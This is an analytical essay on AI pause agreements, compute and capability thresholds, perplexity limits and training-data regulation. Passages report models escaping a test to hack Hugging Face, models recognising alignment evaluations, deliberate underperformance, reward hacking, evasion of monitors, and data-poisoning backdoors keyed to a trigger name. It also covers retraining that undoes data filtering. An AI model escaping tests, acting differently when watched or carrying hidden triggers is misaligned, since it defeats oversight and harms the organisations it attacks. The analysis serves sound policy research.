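They also depend on the level of danger. The payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but Gan's simulation, which assumes that full-speed development carries a 75% risk, gives 80%. At 80%, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than restart such a dangerous race, and the follower would know this. The threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and monitoring becomes too expensive at month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead, the agreement lasts only to month 0.1,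 because a pause prevents less harm. Convincing governments that AI is more dangerous would therefore not always make an agreement easier to keep.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing firms and finds a similar effect. If a technology stays dangerous after firms stop improving it, a high but steady risk cannot stop the race, because firms already in great danger have little left to protect. Risk restrains them only if it grows as they advance. The paper also complicates Gan's reliance on the threat to restart. When firms can reverse a halt, their threats to resume can keep a race going after it would otherwise have ended.

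Finally, Gan treats the leader as defeated once the follower surpasses the leader's halted models. Yet in the main example, a leader that ignores the cheating for the full 36 months still completes development first, at month 39.6. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain nothing by cheating. The shrinking window is a problem only if a country could exploit a temporary lead immediately.

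### What rivals know about each other

Governments do not always know how advanced their rivals are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines how this uncertainty affects the care governments take. In its model, two countries with some research capability compete to build a dangerous military technology. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and each unit of safety lowers its performance in the race by one unit. The winner then uses the technology. If it chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% risk of a disaster that harms both countries. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much a country minds the other winning safely.

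In the simplest case, both capabilities are public and the better performer always wins. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.9, a lead of 0.9 lets the leader be perfectly safe. With half that lead it accepts a 50% chance of disaster, and with no lead it abandons safety. When luck plays a larger part, reducing safety is less likely to win the race, and both countries take more care.

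Secrecy can also be dangerous, because a country may cut corners when it wrongly believes it is behind. In 1957 the US Air Force privately thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is safer than secrecy unless a small lead is very likely to decide the race, which they expect in the final stages of a race or in a well-understood field.

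Inspections during a pause would show each country how close the other is. If the agreement then collapsed late in the race, two nearly equal rivals would resume the race in the conditions that are most dangerous in the model. A leader that paused alone until its rival drew level would run the same risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that position matters. People who fell behind in a short race game made more unsafe choices, but this finding came from exploratory analysis, and the game involved risks to the players themselves, not to society.

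Countries in this model choose their safety level once and cannot wait, build up safety knowledge or sign a treaty. The model therefore explains why rivals cut corners but cannot show whether a pause would stop them. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn in *Information in risky technology races* against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

### Would a pause backfire?

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose argues partly from compute overhang, the worry that AI would leap ahead once a pause ended. Belrose cites a rate at which computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, so AI would run at least 16 times faster after a ten-year pause. The overhang is much larger in Gan's model, where computing power grows 16-fold in two years.

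Ideas could also pile up during a pause. The AI Futures Project thinks companies might spend the time generating training data for later, and that people would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. Better training methods may be harder to stockpile. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that progress in algorithms comes from computing power spent on experiments, so less computing power means fewer new ideas. If that is right, a halt that covers experiments would leave a smaller backlog than one that covers only the largest training runs. However, the forecast excludes the possibility that AI rapidly improves itself through software alone, in which case ideas might accumulate much faster.

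To isolate the effect of the overhang, Gan assumes in the companion paper that safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%. Using an early, fairly safe model during the pause adds little danger, and the extra computing power afterwards lets the developer get through the most dangerous stages faster. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk because the model already in use is too dangerous to keep using during the pause.

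This does not answer the critics, who believe that the same advance is more dangerous when it comes faster. Gan assumes that speed makes no difference, and acknowledges that the result depends on this. Gan's numbers allow a rough but fairer test. After a year's pause, capability research runs up to twice as fast as it otherwise would have. If this doubles the danger of each advance, and a year of ordinary safety research multiplies the danger by 0.36, the danger falls to 0.72 of its original level. The pause still helps in this case, but if safety research were less than about two-thirds as productive as Gan assumes, the first advances after the pause would be more dangerous than without it.

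The risk of a sudden jump also depends on how the pause ends. A critic in the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire* agreed that pausing and then removing all limits would make such a jump more likely. Belrose accepts that a gradual exit would shrink the jump, but expects countries outside the pause to catch up and create pressure to end it hastily. Gan's model supports this for a country pausing alone, since after 12 months the leader has no lead left and no time for a gradual exit. An agreement between the main rivals removes most of that pressure while it holds, but it also allows a longer pause, and so a larger overhang if it collapses. The AI Futures Project, which favours pacing, admits that unused computing power could then cause a very fast takeoff, and says this is why its Plan A lets each country disable the other's chips.

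Belrose supports the objection that a halt would leave safety researchers with outdated models by pointing to the years before GPT-3, when researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to study. Belrose thinks their theories did little good and possibly some harm. Gan's companion paper allows for this by assuming that better models make safety research three times as productive. In this model, the best time for a 12-month pause is still the beginning, as long as early discoveries remain useful. If half of that knowledge becomes obsolete along the way, the best start moves to month 9.2, but waiting until then only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 27%.

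These results favour a pause that starts once AI can automate software engineering, much later than the pause Belrose opposed. They are least convincing for long pauses, because Gan assumes that researchers learn as much from a third year of studying the same frozen models as from the first. If researchers ran out of useful experiments, the added safety would stop growing while the overhang continued to build.

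In a note added to the essay, Belrose goes further, arguing that even a workable worldwide pause would do more harm than good because the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. Gan's calculations leave this risk out. *Pause For Thought* dismisses the worry as silly, arguing that global treaties usually fail because governments don't sign them or because they don't work.

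## How well computing power and capability tests work as legal triggers

Gan's models represent capability as a single number, F, which nobody can measure in a real AI system. A law needs a trigger that developers and officials can measure, and legislators in Europe and the United States have mostly chosen training compute.

California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), sets out criteria for a good trigger. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the calculation is, and whether outsiders can check it.

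Training compute does fairly well on all three counts. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty, about 12,800 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take three months to perform 10²⁶ operations. A developer can also calculate the total from the model's size and the amount of training data. Training on text takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁵ operations. An official who doubted the company's total could compare it with chip purchases and electricity bills. More compute also usually produces a more capable model, as long as the methods stay the same.

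### The thresholds in law

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Company-size test | None | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the fuller duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it | Publish a safety framework and a report on each frontier model | Publish a safety framework |
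| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Applies from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on grounds such as its number of users. In either case, the developer must test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act has separate rules for particular uses of AI and for training data.

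SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year have fuller duties, according to the National Law Review. They must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the law sets no standard for the framework. It only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with such risks, in the words of a California State Assembly analysis. New York's amended law closely follows California's definitions, and Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

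California's approach is to gather evidence first and regulate more firmly later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check their claims. A rough threshold is tolerable here because a mistake means that a harmless developer does some unnecessary paperwork or the public misses a report. Under a pause, the same mistake would ban a harmless model or allow a dangerous one.

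### Frontier models below the threshold

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this in December and explained that better algorithms have contributed more to recent capability gains than larger training runs. He expects that a developer could in future stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even if nothing restrained its research, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP.

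California's count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Anthropic's figure includes them too, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, so a difference in accounting doesn't explain the low totals.

SB 53 may still cover Anthropic, because a single model above the threshold makes its developer a frontier developer, and a commenter in the same thread guesses that the company's largest models exceeded it. But the law requires a transparency report only when a company deploys a frontier model, so a developer could release one of the world's best models without a report if the model fell just below the threshold. A newcomer that reached the frontier using only training runs below the threshold would have no duties under the law.

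Better algorithms will widen this gap every year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer needs only a sixth as much compute to reach the same capability a year later. To keep a 10²⁶ cap at a constant level of capability, a regulator would have to lower it after *t* years to

cap = 10²⁶ / 6ᵗ

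If the regulator lowered a cap of 10²⁶ sixfold each year, it would fall to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two, passing below the EU's threshold in a little over 15 months. If the regulator left the cap at 10²⁶, a training run just under it after two years would match a run using 36 times as much compute with today's methods. At the draft treaty's slower, threefold rate, the cap would still fall to 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. At the sixfold rate, a model banned when that treaty began would fall outside its reporting rule after about two years and seven months, instead of a little over four years.

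Lowering the cap also brings many more organisations under the rule. At the draft treaty's prices and chip speeds, completing a 10²⁶ run in three months takes about $400 million worth of H100s, which few organisations own. A run of 2.8 × 10²⁴ in the same time takes about 360 chips, worth some $11 million. Within two years, the rule would have to cover universities and mid-sized firms as well as the handful of companies it first restrained.

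The calculation probably overstates how fast the cap must fall. Many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. A developer forced to train smaller models would therefore miss some of the measured gains. But AI systems that help with research could speed up the discovery of new methods, so a legislature could not simply write today's rate into law.

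Regular reviews can correct for some of this. The European Commission can amend its threshold as algorithms improve. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. At the sixfold rate, a threshold set correctly at one annual review would be six times too high by the next.

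The problem is harder for Plan A, because it requires companies to publish their algorithms and relies on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN worries that unmonitored clusters may be large enough already or soon. Someone replied in the thread that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities will need. Nobody knows that yet, but if smaller training runs are enough, a secret project would be easier and a pause couldn't last as long.

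### Computing power spent on use

None of these thresholds counts inference compute, the computing power used to run a finished model. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and they often do better when they write more. A user can also have a model try a task many times and keep the best attempt, or have many copies work on different parts of the task.

Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore performs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens, and about 2 × 10¹⁶ if it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning. The second answer takes about a hundred times as much computation and may be much better, but the model's training compute is the same in both cases.

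The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast over a recent two-year period as over the previous two years. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that either change caused the acceleration, but a compute threshold would capture only part of either change. SB 53 counts the computing power used for reinforcement learning, but neither it nor the EU Act counts the computing power a model uses to reason when answering users. A regulator could lower the threshold to account for heavy use, but would have to guess how much computing power future users will need.

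### Testing for dangerous abilities

A capability threshold avoids these conversions because testers examine the ability directly. The developer or regulator first names an ability that would be unacceptable without safeguards, such as helping a person with basic training make and use a biological weapon. Testers then choose tasks that stand in for that ability. For cyberattacks, they can give a model a practice network to attack and see how far it gets.

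A model's ability to help people build biological weapons is harder to test, because testers can't ask volunteers to build one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a simulation in which novices attempt the main steps of an attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference between the groups' success rates measures how much the model helps. If 10% succeeded without the model and 25% with it, for example, the model would have added 15 percentage points. Lawmakers would still have to decide how large an increase is too large, and whether success in a simulation means success with a real pathogen.

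A low score may also mean only that the testers did not try hard enough. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate forecasts for AI agents with basic tools and prompts and for agents whose developers have optimised both. Customers keep improving their tools after a model's release, so a test done before release can understate what they will eventually achieve. Regulators can ask for large testing budgets and a safety margin, but someone with an open-weight model can also retrain it and keep trying for years.

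Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a broad exam for language models, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had scored 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. According to Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% by answering correctly. A test that every new model passes can still serve as a single trigger, but it is useless for a ceiling that rises in steps, as under Plan A, because it no longer separates one generation from the next.

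The most troubling weakness is that models increasingly recognise tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. These evaluations check how a model chooses to behave, for instance whether it breaks rules when it thinks it won't be caught. If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

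The 96% figure doesn't mean the model was sure it was being tested, or that it changed its behaviour in 96% of cases. It also doesn't come from tests of weapons knowledge or hacking, where the corresponding danger is that a model deliberately does badly. Testers can guard against that by retraining the model to perform the task and seeing whether its score jumps. They have no equally simple way to find out how a model would behave if it were certain nobody was watching.

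Compute thresholds and capability tests can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The EU Act already combines them: a developer whose model passes the compute threshold must test it. The threshold then only has to select models worth testing, so a regulator can set it low and accept many false alarms. This combination works less well for a ban on training, because the tests come after the model exists. It would also miss a dangerous model trained below the threshold, unless someone noticed the danger another way.

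### OpenAI's limits and the perplexity yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed measuring how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A developer can take this measure during training and compare it across generations of models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that companies should track it. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman adopted the idea for their proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. According to Constantin, they said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but not where it should lie, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

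Language models learn by giving a probability to every possible next token. If the model gives the token that actually comes next a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. Averaging over N tokens gives the log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69. Lower scores mean better predictions. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-6.2 Astra had a log-perplexity of 0.761 and an unreleased November model had 0.732, according to 机器之心. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at scores between about 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be and suspects that nobody is testing for them yet.

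That uncertainty is the best argument for his measure, perplexity. A test for biological weapons detects only the ability its designers thought of, whereas a sharp fall in perplexity can be a sign of abilities nobody has anticipated. Developers can also measure perplexity before reinforcement learning, which carries its own risks. Companies normally keep these figures private, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thanked OpenAI for publishing them despite the real disadvantage to itself.

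Raw loss scores from different companies are not comparable, however. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Manheim (posting as Davidmanheim, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 200 on the same passage. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 320, the first scores 0.80 and the second 0.625, even though they predict the passage equally well. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is easy. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would do it. An agreement would also need a common test text that no company could train on.

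Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own scores in return, but he does not think perplexity should be the main basis for a limit. First, perplexity is measured before reinforcement learning, so it leaves out everything a model gains from that training. The table below shows how large those gains have been. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

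| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. The relationship between loss and capability has not become steadier since. 机器之心 reports that the evaluator METR found OpenAI's loss has fallen roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026, while capability scores have not sped up as much.

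Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily worsen the perplexity score without making the finished product worse. A company might change how training winds down, add a second training goal or let its training data become less like the test text. Customers pay for capability rather than low perplexity, so a company that wanted a low capability score would have to sell a worse model or lie.

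*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a developer could evade a perplexity limit. A model that could never produce the letter Z would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, making its perplexity infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot this trick, and they could briefly retrain a model to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. But they might struggle to tell whether an unusual training method was an evasion or a genuine improvement.

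Third, Kaplan fears that a cap on pretraining would push labs to use smaller base models and much more reinforcement learning, which he considers the riskier stage. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a flaw in how one of them awards points can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task. In automated tests of four recent Claude models, misalignment was lower in those with stronger pretraining, falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

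Kaplan acknowledges that four models from one company are weak evidence. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, which may partly explain its good score. Stronger pretraining also carries a risk, because OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves human monitors less to read. Kaplan answers that the AI systems used as monitors will also improve, but he has not shown that they will keep up.

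Larsen, Lifland and Westover accept much of this criticism but still favour a perplexity limit. They think existing base models might already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap. They also expect unused training methods to accumulate under the cap. They would therefore add further limits, including one on research into pretraining methods, and appoint an outside adjudicator. They and Kaplan disagree largely about how much extra reinforcement learning a cap would cause. Labs already have strong commercial reasons to do as much reinforcement learning as they can, so the cap might divert less effort to it than he fears.

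Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning and combine it with capability scores taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and measures of how much AI research AI systems do. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would examine models before release. A developer might also have to wait some days before using a new model for capability research. These checks matter because a company's best model is often unreleased. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 in November, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model.

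### Regulating the company

Several of Kaplan's measures apply to a laboratory's conduct as a whole, and some lawmakers and researchers want the law to work the same way. A regulator would use revenue, research spending or total computing power to identify companies capable of building dangerous models, rather than deciding which models are dangerous. Those companies would have duties covering all their work, such as protecting their models from theft, letting inspectors in and reporting what their AI systems do internally. A new algorithm that cut the cost of training would not release a company from these duties. Lorica wants people to watch how much development work AI does and whether monitoring is improving, and both are easier to assess for a whole company than for a single model.

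SB 53 partly bases its duties on company size, through a revenue test. But a developer must exceed both the compute threshold and $500 million in revenue before the fuller duties apply, so the revenue test narrows the law. If meeting either test were enough, a large company could not escape those duties by training more efficiently, but the law would also cover many big firms that build no frontier models. Research spending on general-purpose AI would be a better test than revenue, because a well-funded laboratory may sell nothing until it has built something very powerful. Accountants could check the figure, although companies would have some freedom to decide which salaries and chips to count.

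Even a law that covers the right companies has to specify what they must do. OpenAI's revenue is far above California's revenue threshold, but SB 53 did not cover an incident in which its models hacked another company, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, and that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards.

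Company-based rules leave a larger gap when the goal is a worldwide pause. They are suitable when only a few rich firms can build frontier models, and they could slow those firms more reliably than a compute threshold does. But they would not cover a military laboratory or a small group with no revenue, and more such groups will be able to build frontier models as training gets cheaper.

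## Experiments on training data as the thing to regulate

A rule about training data might reach groups too small to meet a compute threshold or a revenue test, since they still need data to train on. People want such rules for three reasons. Privacy and copyright laws protect people whose personal details, writing and pictures end up in training sets. Biosecurity researchers want to keep dangerous knowledge out of models. Security researchers worry that someone could corrupt a training set so that the model later misbehaves. Most data laws in force concern privacy and copyright, while most of the experiments concern dangerous knowledge and corrupted data.

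### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained without text on dangerous biology would still lack that knowledge after release, when anyone can retrain it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Before training, they compiled key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on risky topics and discarded any training document that contained at least two. This removed about 8% of the main training set. In a less strict version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. This review took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

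The researchers then tested the models on fairly harmless facts that stand in for knowledge of biological weapons. They first had to fix the public test, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. On a version that did not let the models compare the answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

Next, the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with the best of those safeguards. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly broke the other safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. That resistance is useful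 because companies often retrain open-weight models for their own purposes and could disable a safeguard by accident.

Filtering did not stop the models from doing well on a separate test of 1,000 questions when they were given a passage containing the answer. A method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics did prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and a supplied passage together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the passage could read it themselves. That is less reassuring now that AI agents can search hundreds of papers and combine what they find.

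Retraining is also cheap: by a later estimate, the computing for one of these 10,000-step attacks costs about $50. Good text for the attack may be harder to get, since the biology test and its companion sets cost over $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a shortage of text on truly dangerous work would protect a filtered model better than the cost of computing does.

Two experiments in 2026 made filtering more effective, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so an article about farming could lose its sentence on disease and keep the rest. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole documents removed, the equivalent was about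 1/30 of the compute. Both methods worked better on larger models, although the token method made the model slightly worse at biology.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a step that deliberately made the model worse at medical text after every 50 ordinary training steps. A filtered model with a billion parameters needed 0.10 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one, and the added step raised this twentyfold, to 2.09 million. But at six operations per parameter for each token, training on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, which one H100 chip can do in less than a minute.

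*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering training data is more effective at removing broad fields of knowledge than at preventing narrow behaviours, and warns of filtering errors and high costs. Models trained without toxic text are sometimes easier to trick, perhaps because they have not learned to recognise it. Adding text may work better for shaping behaviour. According to the research newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, discussion of AI in the training data made a model's behaviour worse, while adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. A regulator who wanted to influence a model's behaviour might therefore have to require some training text as well as ban some, a power that few governments should be trusted with.

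### Restricting hazardous biological data

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as chatbots learn from text. They can help design drugs, and possibly pathogens. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. They compared the models' predictions of how mutations affect proteins with laboratory measurements. For viral proteins, filtering lowered the correlation by 0.124 in the largest model. Predictions for other proteins hardly changed.

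The protection varied by virus family. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, which include HIV, while the correlation for influenza's family fell by only 0.018. Retraining on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, and in the most expensive case this took 12 to 20 hours on an H100 and cost $47 to $79. Larger models cost more to restore, but the price would have to rise a thousandfold to hinder a serious attacker.

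The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Other researchers later retrained it on such genomes from a public database and improved some of its dangerous abilities. An attacker would still need the missing sequences, but a developer's own filter gives little protection while anyone can download them.

Some biosecurity researchers therefore want to control access to the data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of Biosecurity Data Levels. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* describes the system as five tiers, based on how much each type of data would help an AI model gain dangerous abilities, with technical restrictions suited to each tier. The biosecurity specialist Jaime Yassif lists information about human pathogens as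 a candidate for managed access, which would let only approved users obtain the data.

Controlling biological data is more promising than controlling text because good biological data is scarce. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a report by the US National Academies, notes that well-curated datasets are rare outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Measuring how a mutation changes a virus's ability to spread takes skilled people and a secure laboratory. A government could regulate the few laboratories that do such work before they publish, but the controls would mostly affect new data because sequences already stored on thousands of computers could not be recalled.

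Data access controls might also slow legitimate research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the proposal but asks how it would have worked early in the pandemic. Scientists posted the virus's genome online in January 2020, and companies began designing vaccines within days. In an emergency, a control system would need someone with the authority to approve the release of data within hours.

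### Corrupted data that looks harmless

Someone who corrupts a training set usually wants to create a backdoor, meaning bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can strengthen the effect of the poisoned data, although one would expect it to dilute that effect.

Researchers told a model with eight billion parameters to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained numbers but no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these examples never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of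 the others.

The number lists rely on an effect peculiar to models with the same starting parameters, which can pass on traits to each other through apparently unrelated text. But the dilution effect also appeared with poison from other sources, and even in a small image classifier. The table shows how often the unwanted behaviour occurred when the trigger was present.

| Unwanted behaviour | Poisoned examples without the clean ones | With clean examples added |
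|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreading other handwritten digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues suggest that if every list of numbers comes with the name Michael, the data don't distinguish whether the odd trait belongs to the task or to the name, and the model tends to link it to the task. The trait then does not appear in ordinary conversation. Clean lists are evidence that the task does not require the trait, so the model links the trait to Michael instead.

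An inspector who trained a test model on the suspect dataset alone would have found nothing wrong. Licensing each dataset separately would therefore miss some attacks, so regulators would also have to test the finished model. Even those tests could miss an attack if nobody typed the trigger. The experiments used fairly small models and mostly involved further training of existing ones, so nobody knows how easily the effect would arise while training a frontier model. The attack also requires a minimum number of poisoned examples and a feature that the clean data lack.

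*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, so screening each example more carefully does not fully solve the problem.

### What the data laws have produced

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. These duties also cover models below the Act's compute threshold. Slaughter and May's *Just in time* explains that the summary must be public by the time the model goes on sale in the EU. The duty began in August 2025, but officials could not enforce it for another year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that they can now impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

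At first, the largest companies mostly ignored the duty. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summaries for the latest models from OpenAI, Google or Mistral that December. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries from any developer in mid-January. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, listed 39 by early August and later 80, with another 46 models apparently still missing one. The prospect of fines probably explains much of the increase.

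The summaries themselves give little detail. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the amount of training text as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the top band on the form. It names one large public dataset, Common Crawl, and describes the websites OpenAI copied only by type, such as academic repositories and legal resources. AIAL, the research group in Dublin, gave the summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Its August review, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), found that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. An author can't easily tell from such a summary whether a company used her book, and a safety inspector can't tell whether the company removed papers on dangerous viruses.

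Some small developers have shown that fuller disclosure is possible. The French company Pleias received top marks, and the Swiss AI Initiative came close. But they compete less directly with the companies that treat their data as a trade secret. The law has also had some influence abroad. In August, the researchers found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, but they have since found others from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

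California's separate law on disclosing training data has had similar results. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and general.

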